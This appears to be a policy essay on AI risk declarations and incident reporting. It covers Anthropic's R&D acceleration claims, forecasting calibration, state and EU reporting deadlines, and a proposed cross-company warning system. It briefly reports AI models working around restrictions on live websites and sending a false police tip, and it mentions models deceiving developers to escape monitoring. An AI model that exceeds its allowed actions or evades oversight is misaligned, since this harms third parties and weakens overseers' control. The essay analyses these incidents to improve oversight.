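Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about twelve times. Cotra finds this surprisingly close, but the agreement is weak support. METR (2026) warned in its review of an earlier Anthropic risk report that a staff survey provided little evidence about the level of risk, partly because people find it hard to give well-calibrated answers to such questions.

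#### The August report

METR also disagreed with how Anthropic had described its progress in August. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version of the risk report was less definite than the public one. In the private version, Anthropic put the acceleration just below two and called a higher figure plausible, although it thought its estimate was more likely too high than too low. METR calculated that one of the private figures implied an acceleration of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

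The difference between 1.97 and 2 is tiny compared with the uncertainty in either number. The public wording was literally accurate, but it made the evidence look more reassuring than it was. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concluded that the July models had plausibly crossed the early warning threshold. METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from those models was low. Zinner adds that most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking the models hadn't crossed the threshold in July. So METR's complaint was mainly about how confidently Anthropic had reported a borderline result.

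### What could show the November call to be premature

Almost nothing could prove Anthropic's declaration wrong as worded. Zinner points out that Anthropic doesn't specify which future models it has in mind, how much acceleration it expects, or when. If the pace doubles in 2027, the declaration was right, but if it doesn't double until 2030, Anthropic can still say it expected this. Strictly speaking, the declaration is about what the company believed in November 2026, so later events can't contradict it.

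The forecasts behind it may be more precise. METR listed forecasts for future models among the material it couldn't share because of Anthropic's redactions. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) adds that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. Anthropic said the redactions removed information that could help other developers speed up.

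Anthropic could keep such information secret and still make its forecast testable. For example, it could state a 70% chance that its benchmark index will rise at least twice as fast as the old rate between November 2026 and October 2027. The forecast would get a Brier score of 0.09 if this happened and 0.49 if it didn't. Anthropic could also give its detailed forecasts to METR, which could score them later and publish only the result. A new forecast every quarter would start a track record.

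The forecast should cover the cause of AI progress as well as its pace. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes regular figures on how much AI research AI itself performs, how the company divides its computing power, and how well people oversee AI agents. The first two would help an outsider judge whether automation or extra computing power had caused an acceleration.

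Forecasts of whether other companies will cross their thresholds already include a probability and a date. FutureSearch gave a 31% chance that Google DeepMind would report a crossing by the end of 2027, based partly on the model card for Gemini 4 Argon, which lists both of the company's thresholds for machine-learning research as not reached. The forecast will score 0.48 if Google DeepMind has reported a crossing by then and 0.10 if it hasn't.

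A trigger based on test results is also easier to check. X-Risk Daily's *X-Risk Weekly* (2026) reported that OpenAI paused parts of the development of its Astra model in August after internal tests showed major progress in hacking and in writing code as an agent. An outside evaluator with access to the model could repeat those tests. When a company acts on expectations about a model that doesn't exist yet, there is nothing to test, so a published probability matters more.

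### How AI forecasts have turned out

If rewards for early warnings had made AI forecasts badly overconfident, predicted breakthroughs should have arrived late or not at all. In the best-known tests of forecasts about AI capabilities, they have mostly arrived sooner than predicted. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict, held a tournament in 2022 for superforecasters and for experts on various dangers. In 2025 it checked some of their forecasts.

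| Outcome by mid-2025 | Probability from experts | Probability from superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Best score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Best score on QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad | 8.6% | 2.3% |

Both groups expected slower progress, and the superforecasters, who had the best forecasting records, were further off. Multiplying their probabilities for the four outcomes gives about a 1 in 32,000 chance that all four would happen, but that calculation assumes the outcomes were independent. The same fast improvement in language models was behind all four, so the forecasters' errors are closer to one large surprise than to four separate ones.

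Respondents to the early 2025 survey described at the start made the same error over a shorter period when they underestimated OpenAI's risk ratings. In late 2026, Cotra wrote that METR's findings pointed to faster progress than most outside researchers had projected. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) put the pace several months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario, which many readers had considered extreme. That comparison is based on one company's acceleration, and METR found a smaller speed-up of 1.4 times when it included models from all developers.

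Counting milestones that came sooner than expected can exaggerate this pattern because of the surprisingly-early bias. Benchmark scores on a fixed date don't have this problem, so the first three rows of the table are better evidence than a list of early milestones.

Long-range forecasts provide little further help. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND review by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), found too few resolved forecasts to judge calibration. In a large survey of AI researchers, the median date for machines that outperform people at every task was 2047, 13 years earlier than in a survey a year before. The median date for full automation of labour moved from 2164 to 2116. Rewording a question can shift such answers by ten to 15 years, so the direction of the change is more informative than the dates. The Forecasting Research Institute now regularly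 surveys a panel of AI experts, but many of its questions are about 2030 or later.

Timeliness rewards may still inflate forecasts, but this evidence suggests that their effect has been small compared with forecasters' ignorance of how fast AI would improve. An event weight of 1.28 would explain the exaggeration on Metaculus at even odds, but it would have raised the superforecasters' probability for the mathematics gold medal only from 2.3% to 2.9%.

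Past underestimates aren't a good reason to inflate the next forecast. Forecasters who were surprised may already have corrected their views, or overcorrected. Those underestimates were also of test scores, whereas many warnings are about harm. Someone could have predicted the scores perfectly and still been far too confident that a catastrophe would follow.

### Reasons to declare a danger late

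A company that declares its own model dangerous may face expensive safeguards, a delayed product and more scrutiny from regulators. Suppose a declaration costs the company $10 million and prevents $200 million of harm if the danger is real, but only $20 million of that harm would fall on the company. The company expects to gain from declaring only if the danger is more than 50% likely, while society as a whole would gain at any probability above 5%. In that case, the commercial incentive delays the warning far more than any reward for being early is likely to hasten it.

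A company can also delay in several ways without making a false statement. It chooses the tests and can revise the thresholds. The contents page of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists an updated threshold for automated AI research among the changes since the previous report. The revision may well have been an improvement, but outsiders have to judge each new threshold as well as whether the company has met it. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues note in *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) that developers can influence the timing, scope and publication of outside assessments that use confidential information. People who see only public information usually can't tell whether anyone softened or withheld an unwelcome finding.

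The incentive differs between dangers. A biological safeguard can block a narrow set of requests without affecting most customers, whereas automated research is central to Anthropic's business. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the prospectus as a plan to have AI improve AI, with a warning that the company will lose to its rivals if it fails. Declaring that research is accelerating might therefore both invite regulation and attract investors.

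Where Anthropic made its declaration also matters, because a company that sells shares can be sued for leaving a known risk out of its prospectus but is much less likely to be sued over a warning that proves unnecessary. This difference in legal risk itself rewards timeliness, and it may help explain why the wording grew stronger with each filing. New evidence could explain the change equally well, since METR was finishing its assessment during the same weeks.

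Brundage and colleagues propose independent auditors with deep access to confidential information, and rules that stop companies from seeking out a favourable auditor. They also want each conclusion to state the conditions under which it holds and to expire when those conditions change. This would apply to an assurance that a model is below a threshold, and warnings should expire in the same way.

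### Acting before the evidence is complete

The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), which the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio led for a large group of governments, calls the underlying problem an "evidence dilemma". AI can improve so quickly that governments have to consider protective measures before they have much evidence of a risk. Measures taken early may prove ineffective or unnecessary, but if governments wait for proof, the danger may arrive before any protection is ready.

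This is a reason to set a low alarm threshold, and it doesn't require anyone to raise their probability estimate. Sarma and colleagues make a similar argument from military planning, where planners prepare for an attack they consider plausible and very harmful without first agreeing on how likely it is. For AI, Sarma and colleagues suggest naming observable signs that would force a change of plan, such as AI systems completing software projects of several weeks on their own or automating more than half of AI research.

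Preparing without an agreed probability works well when the precaution is minor. It is harder when the precaution is burdensome, because whether to take it depends on whether the risk is nearer 2% or 20%. Someone also has to decide how long to keep up a burdensome precaution if nothing happens, and a plan without probabilities gives no guidance on that.

Anthropic's policy shows the same divide. Once it meets the research threshold, the company plans to record critical development work, use AI to look for suspicious behaviour by people and AI systems, and test its models' alignment more systematically. These steps are useful even if the acceleration comes later than expected. Anthropic also recommends more demanding measures for the whole industry, but says "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

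## Reporting AI incidents quickly and correctly

Anthropic's planned checks for suspicious behaviour will sometimes show that something has already gone wrong. A capability warning is about what a model may soon be able to do, whereas after an incident, people know that something happened but may not know what, why or whether it will spread.

Suppose an AI agent working for a hospital appears to delete patient records on a Monday. By Wednesday the agent's developer is 95% sure that the agent deleted them, but only 50% sure that a fault in the model was the cause. The main alternative is that an intruder with a stolen password gave the order. The developer also sees a 30% chance that the same fault threatens other customers. Other hospitals should disconnect the agent if the model is faulty, but disconnecting it does little good if an intruder gave the order, in which case the hospital needs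 new passwords.

### From first alert to public warning

A report usually passes through five steps, and haste does more damage at some of them than at others.

1. Detection: software or a person notices something odd. A low alarm threshold produces many false alarms here, but each one costs only a reviewer's time.
2. Triage: someone decides how serious the event is and who should deal with it. Haste often produces the wrong cause, because the agent's output is visible at once while the records of who logged in may take days to collect.
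3. First report: the developer tells an authority. A rushed report can turn a 50% guess about the cause into a plain statement.
4. Correction: the developer revises the report. Speed is helpful here, since people go on acting on the old version until they see the new one.
5. Public alert: an authority or the developer warns everyone who might be affected. This is the hardest step to take back.

A sensible system therefore moves quickly through the first three steps, provided the first report can include doubts, and requires more evidence before the fifth. Other fields have built parts of such a system. Mengesha points to international health rules that require countries to pass on warning signals within a set time, and to the standard incident categories used in nuclear safety, which help people avoid arguing about terms during a crisis.

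### Four reporting clocks

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) and New York's RAISE Act both require developers of the largest AI models to report "critical safety incidents", which they define in the same way. The term covers theft of a model's weights, tampering with them, and loss of control of a model, if any of these leads to death or injury. It also covers harm from a catastrophic risk, and a model deceiving its developer to escape monitoring in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Only the deception criterion can apply before anyone has been harmed.

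Article 73 of the EU AI Act covers serious incidents involving high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring or medical devices. A separate EU code of practice covers general-purpose models that pose systemic risks.

| Rule | What starts the clock | Time allowed | Incomplete first report | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Discovering the incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | A short statement is enough, and amending it is optional | In force since 1 January 2026 |
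| New York's RAISE Act | Determining that an incident occurred, or learning facts that support a "reasonable belief" that it did | 72 hours, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | As in California | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Establishing a causal link or a reasonable likelihood of one, with a final limit that runs from awareness of the incident | Immediately, and at most 15 days after awareness (10 for a death, 2 for a widespread infringement or serious disruption of critical infrastructure) | Allowed, with a complete report to follow | Applies on paper, probably with little effect yet |
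| EU code of practice | Becoming aware of the model's involvement | 2 days for critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm | Allowed, with updates at least every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolution | In use, but voluntary |

Under the two American laws, developers send 24-hour reports to whichever authority can deal with the danger, such as the police, and other reports to a state office. CounselStack reproduces the four items on California's form: the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether it involved internal use of the model. New York's form, in the New York State Senate's *Section 1422* (2026), has the same four. Neither form has an item for how sure the developer is.

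Article 73 is in an odd position because the Act's general start date has passed, but the rules that determine which systems count as high-risk haven't started. FPF's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026) notes that the Digital Omnibus, a law that amended the Act in July 2026, left the general start date in August unchanged. But the Omnibus itself, the European Union's *Regulation 2026/1744* (2026), postponed the classification rules until December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit, and until August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. According to the recitals of the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), they were postponed because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready.

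The Omnibus also exempts most high-risk systems that reach the market before those dates, unless their design later changes significantly. Every system on sale in December 2026 falls into that group. Article 73's reporting deadlines therefore probably bind almost nobody before December 2027, even though the Omnibus doesn't list the article among the postponed rules. The European Commission has begun to prepare for it. In *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025), it asked companies for examples of how the duty to report incidents overlaps with other reporting rules.

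Developers of general-purpose models have had a legal duty to report serious incidents "without undue delay" since August 2025, and the National Law Review confirms that the Omnibus didn't postpone it. The code of practice sets specific reporting deadlines for companies that sign it.

The law firm DWT's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) warns that an executive order directs federal agencies to challenge state AI laws they consider too burdensome, and that the two American laws could be prime targets.

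### Whether the penalties favour over-reporting

California can fine a large developer up to $1 million for failing to report an incident, according to Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15*. The New York State Senate's *Senate Bill 8828* (2026) sets the limit at $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Both states also forbid materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk but exempt reasonable statements made in good faith, so a developer can be fined for reporting late but not for an honest mistake.

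Suppose filing a report costs a developer $100,000 in staff time and legal advice, and failing to report a real incident leads to a $1 million fine half the time. Filing saves money on average if the developer is more than 20% sure that an incident is real. At that threshold, many reports will turn out to be wrong. If the state also charged $500,000 for each mistaken report, the threshold would rise to 60%, and the developer would not report incidents it thought were only slightly more likely than not to be real.

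A threshold of 20% seems reasonable for a confidential report to an office that can ask questions before it acts, but it would be too low for a public alert. A developer who is 20% sure that an event qualifies may write as if it were certain, because the form requires reasons why it does. The deadline then leads to a prematurely overconfident report, even though the developer was right to file one.

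In practice, the pressure to keep quiet may be stronger. If a report would also cost the developer $500,000 in lost business, the expected fine would never be large enough to make reporting the less expensive choice. California's maximum fine is less than 18 hours' revenue for a large developer, which the law defines as one with annual revenue above $500 million. The narrow definition of an incident also makes it easier for developers to decide that an awkward event doesn't count.

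A developer that has already missed the deadline may have even less reason to report, because the late report would reveal the violation. A penalty that grows daily would help only if the authority already knew that something had happened. Greatly reducing the penalty for developers that report late but unprompted would work better.

Under the Omnibus, the EU's AI Office can fine companies for giving incorrect, incomplete or misleading information in reply to a request about the systems it supervises. This discourages evasive answers, but it could also penalize honest ones, because most honest answers are incomplete in the first days after an incident. The AI Office could avoid this by accepting "not yet known", with a date for the next update, as a complete answer.

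### Clocks that start when somebody notices

Suppose a log records an agent's strange behaviour on day 0. By day 5 engineers have enough evidence to reasonably believe it was a critical safety incident, but they don't confirm it until day 30. New York's deadline falls on day 8. In California, a developer could argue that it discovered the incident only on day 30, which would put the deadline on day 45. A deadline that runs from confirmation rewards slow investigation, because each extra day spent confirming the incident delays the deadline by a day.

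New York's wording largely closes that gap because it depends on the facts the developer has, not on when the developer chooses to draw a conclusion. But it doesn't help if nobody looks at the log. The EU code has a similar weakness because its reporting period starts only when a company learns that its own model was involved, which may be weeks after it hears about a power failure on the news.

*Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (Anthropic, October 2026) gives a real example. During tests and internal work, Anthropic's Claude models took unintended actions on real websites, some run by US government agencies. In most cases the model worked around a restriction instead of stopping. In July, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. Fortune reported that the police called the two-month delay in detecting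 and reporting it "unacceptable".

The police system marked the tip as spam, and Anthropic described the overall impact of the incidents as minimal. Probably none of the American reporting deadlines would have applied, even if New York's had been in force, because nobody was hurt and a false tip falls far short of a catastrophic risk. But the tip was a false alarm in the police's own warning system, and enough false alarms could cause police to miss genuine tips.

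A shorter deadline might not have helped much either. If 55 of the 60 days had passed before anyone at Anthropic noticed the tip, even a 24-hour rule could have shortened the delay by only four days. Most of the possible gain would have come from checking what the model was doing on live websites. Anthropic has since suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations, which prevents this kind of incident rather than speeding up reporting.

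It seems better to count the reporting deadline from the first internal alert, as recorded automatically, than from the incident itself. A California Assembly analysis of an earlier version of the bill described the deadline as 15 days from the incident. That rule would remove the reward for not noticing incidents, but a developer who learned of one on day 20 would already have broken the law, and a cautious company might report every anomaly to be safe. Developers should probably also have to state when the incident happened, so that regulators could see which companies are slow to notice incidents.

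### When warnings outrun the response

Fast warnings also achieve little if nobody has time to act on them. Anthropic keeps a public ledger of software flaws that its AI has found. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Infosecurity Magazine, November 2026) describes a critical review by the security firm VulnCheck, which counted 217 flaws marked as fixed and another 4,866 that Anthropic had reported to the software's maintainers.

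About 4% of the reported flaws are therefore listed as fixed. Some of the other reports may be recent, and maintainers may have fixed some flaws without anyone updating the ledger, so the figure doesn't show that the other 96% were false alarms. It suggests that finding flaws has become much easier than repairing them. If the maintainers together repaired 100 a month, the backlog would take four years to clear, even with no new reports.

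Suppose 100 of the 4,866 flaws are truly dangerous. If maintainers work through the list in random order at that rate, they will repair about two of the dangerous ones in the first month. If honest severity ratings place all 100 among the top 500, they will repair about 20. But senders have a reason to rate their reports as severe, because high ratings get attention. If senders put half of the whole list in the top category, maintainers will repair only about four. Maintainers would do better to record how often each sender's "critical" flaws prove critical, and to give priority to senders whose ratings have been accurate.

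The sender can also reduce the work each report creates, for instance by including a tested fix or combining reports of the same underlying flaw. When the queue is long, this may protect more people than finding the next flaw a week sooner.

### How incident databases handle doubtful reports

Two public collections are meant to show what is going wrong with AI in general. Anyone can submit an incident to the AI Incident Database, and its editors review the submissions. The database accepts unproven claims and labels the companies and victims involved as "alleged". News articles about the same event share one incident number, so extra coverage adds reports but not incidents. Editors can revise an entry as facts emerge, and the database keeps a history of the changes. It also has a place for responses from the accused organisations.

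The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, relies more on automation. Its AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor gathers news articles and uses software to group those that seem to describe the same event. It separates incidents, in which harm has occurred, from hazards, which could plausibly lead to harm. The automated process is faster than human review and covers more countries, but it depends on journalists to report events accurately, and a correction is likely to reach the monitor only if a news outlet publishes one.

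Small errors in grouping articles by incident can greatly change the incident count. Suppose 100 incidents receive an average of 20 articles each, and the software wrongly treats 1% of the 2,000 articles as separate events. It will count 120 incidents instead of 100, and most of the extra 20 will be duplicates of the most heavily covered incidents.

Neither collection can show how common AI incidents are, because an event that no journalist hears about may never appear, and a famous company's minor failure may get more attention than an unknown company's serious one. The collections are more useful for learning how a particular kind of failure happens. For that purpose, a doubtful report does little harm if it is clearly labeled, and it may be the first sign of a pattern. Researchers who count incidents should include only confirmed reports and allow enough time for confirmation before comparing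 recent months with earlier ones.

The official American reports will add little public detail at first. Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* links to a confidential portal where developers and the public can report incidents to California's emergency office. The office must review reports from developers and may review those from the public. The reports are exempt from public records law. The office's first annual summary is due on 1 January 2027, according to the State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*. An incident from January 2026 could therefore take almost a year to reach the public, and then only in anonymous totals.

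### A warning system modelled on banking

Other AI companies may need to know about an incident long before an annual summary appears, because a trick that defeats one company's safeguards may work on another's. *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (Mehta, 2026) proposes a system for spotting such shared risks. It borrows from the banking rules that followed the 2008 financial crisis, under which regulators look for dangers building up across many banks as well as inside each one. The proposed system covers AI systems that companies use internally, so it would apply to events like the false police tip.

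In the first layer, company staff, outside testers and government evaluators would send findings to a central coordinator in a standard format. The coordinator would sort them by severity and pass them to one of four expert groups, one each for cyberattacks, biological and chemical threats, loss of control, and theft or sabotage of models. Each group would have a response plan ready and be independent of the company whose report it received. If the same method of defeating safeguards worked at two or more companies within a reporting period, the coordinator would treat it as a sign of a wider problem.

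The second layer sets safety requirements, much as banks have to hold more capital against riskier loans. One of its three measures estimates how much damage a misbehaving model could do:

$$\text{compute at risk} = C \times A \times R.$$

Here $C$ is the computing power used in training, $A$ is how independently the model acts and $R$ is how far its effects could reach, the last two on a scale from 0 to 1. A second measure counts hours of expert testing, with more weight for independent testers and for those with deeper access. Under Mehta's provisional weights, 500 hours by a fully independent tester who can only send the model questions count as 100, as do 200 hours by a tester with full access but an independence weight of one half. The third measures how consistently the model behaves safely under pressure. A model with a high risk or poor test results would face tighter controls, such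 as more isolation or a slower rollout. Controls on everyone would also tighten when the industry was advancing quickly.

The two layers could work against each other. If a company's own report leads to tighter controls on its models, it has a reason to report late. Mehta recognises that companies may similarly conceal progress to avoid stricter rules, and suggests gradual adjustments, audits and penalties for misreporting. A simpler safeguard would be to let a single report change the sender's requirements only if another source confirms it or the danger is urgent.

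Mehta also suggests issuing a warning when several companies cross a dangerous-capability threshold in the same period. As with the 20 monitors described earlier, a false alarm becomes more likely as the number of companies grows. If each company's test has a 10% chance of wrongly showing a crossing, the chance that two or more do so is 8% with five companies and 26% with ten. The number of crossings needed for a warning should therefore rise with the number of companies.

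Mehta hasn't tested the system and proposes starting with voluntary trials and simulated emergencies. The trials would measure how quickly reports reach the right people, how many protective steps follow, how long security breaches last and how good the disclosures are. They should also count false alarms, because otherwise the fastest coordinator could be rated the best even if many of its reports were wrong.

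The comparison with banking has limits, and Mehta sets out several. Nobody can check a model's capabilities the way auditors check a bank's balance sheet. AI can change within weeks, and no central bank can step in with emergency money if the safeguards fail. The precise-looking measures might therefore give false reassurance. The reporting layer seems useful even if the measures don't work, because only someone who sees reports from several companies can notice that they share a problem.

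### Reports that can change

The simplest improvement to existing rules would be to date every statement in a report and give a probability for it. In the hospital case, the developer might file these estimates:

| Statement | Day 2 | Day 15 | Day 45 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent deleted the records | 95% | 99% | 99% |
| A fault in the model caused it | 50% | 75% | 3% |
| The same fault threatens other customers | 30% | 45% | 1% |

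On day 45 the investigators find that an intruder used a stolen password. The estimate of 75% now looks bad, but it may have been right given the evidence on day 15. Other hospitals could have prepared to disconnect the agent without actually disconnecting it, and this kind of graded response also limits the damage from false alarms. If the developer had simply written on day 2 that the model was at fault, those hospitals might have disconnected the agent for six weeks.

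Stated probabilities also let a regulator check the developer's calibration over many reports, provided the regulator scores each estimate as it stood on a date fixed in advance, such as day 15. Any reward for speed should depend only on when the report arrives, so that the event weight stays at 1.

Follow-up reports should be compulsory. In California and New York, a developer that learns more after its first report "may" amend it. Suppose 20 out of 100 first reports overstate the harm and another 20 understate it. If developers correct 90% of the overstatements but only 30% of the understatements, 2 overstatements and 14 understatements will remain. The first reports had no overall bias, but the corrected record makes AI look safer than it is. The EU code avoids much of this problem with updates every four weeks and a final report. Each correction should also go to everyone who received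 the original report.

Developers need some protection if they are to correct their reports honestly. The good-faith exemptions in the American laws are a start, but a correction could still reveal that the first report was late or careless. Regulators could promise not to penalise an error that a developer corrects soon after finding it, unless the developer knew at the time that the statement was false. A developer that caused harm should still be responsible for it, however well it reports the incident.

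Finally, regulators should publish how many alarms were false, how many incidents went unreported and how many cases are still open. They should assess every report at the same age, because clear cases tend to close first. Suppose a regulator receives 40 reports in a quarter. A month later it has confirmed 10, dismissed two and left 28 open, so 83% of the closed cases were real incidents. After six months it has confirmed 14, dismissed 22 and left four open, and the share of closed cases that were real has fallen to 39%.

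Missed incidents are harder to count, because someone has to look for them among events that raised no alarm. If a company runs a million agent sessions a month and auditors find nothing wrong in a random 3,000 that the monitor passed, the true rate of misses could still be as high as one in 1,000, or about 1,000 a month. Larger samples would narrow the range, and so would a way for outsiders, such as police who receive a strange tip, to report possible incidents.

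New York could adopt much of this without a new law. The RAISE Act lets the new office consider further reporting requirements, including information from after an incident, and the office could use this power to require probabilities and follow-up reports. DWT notes that California's law gives the state's emergency office no similarly broad power to make rules, so requiring follow-up reports there would probably take new legislation.
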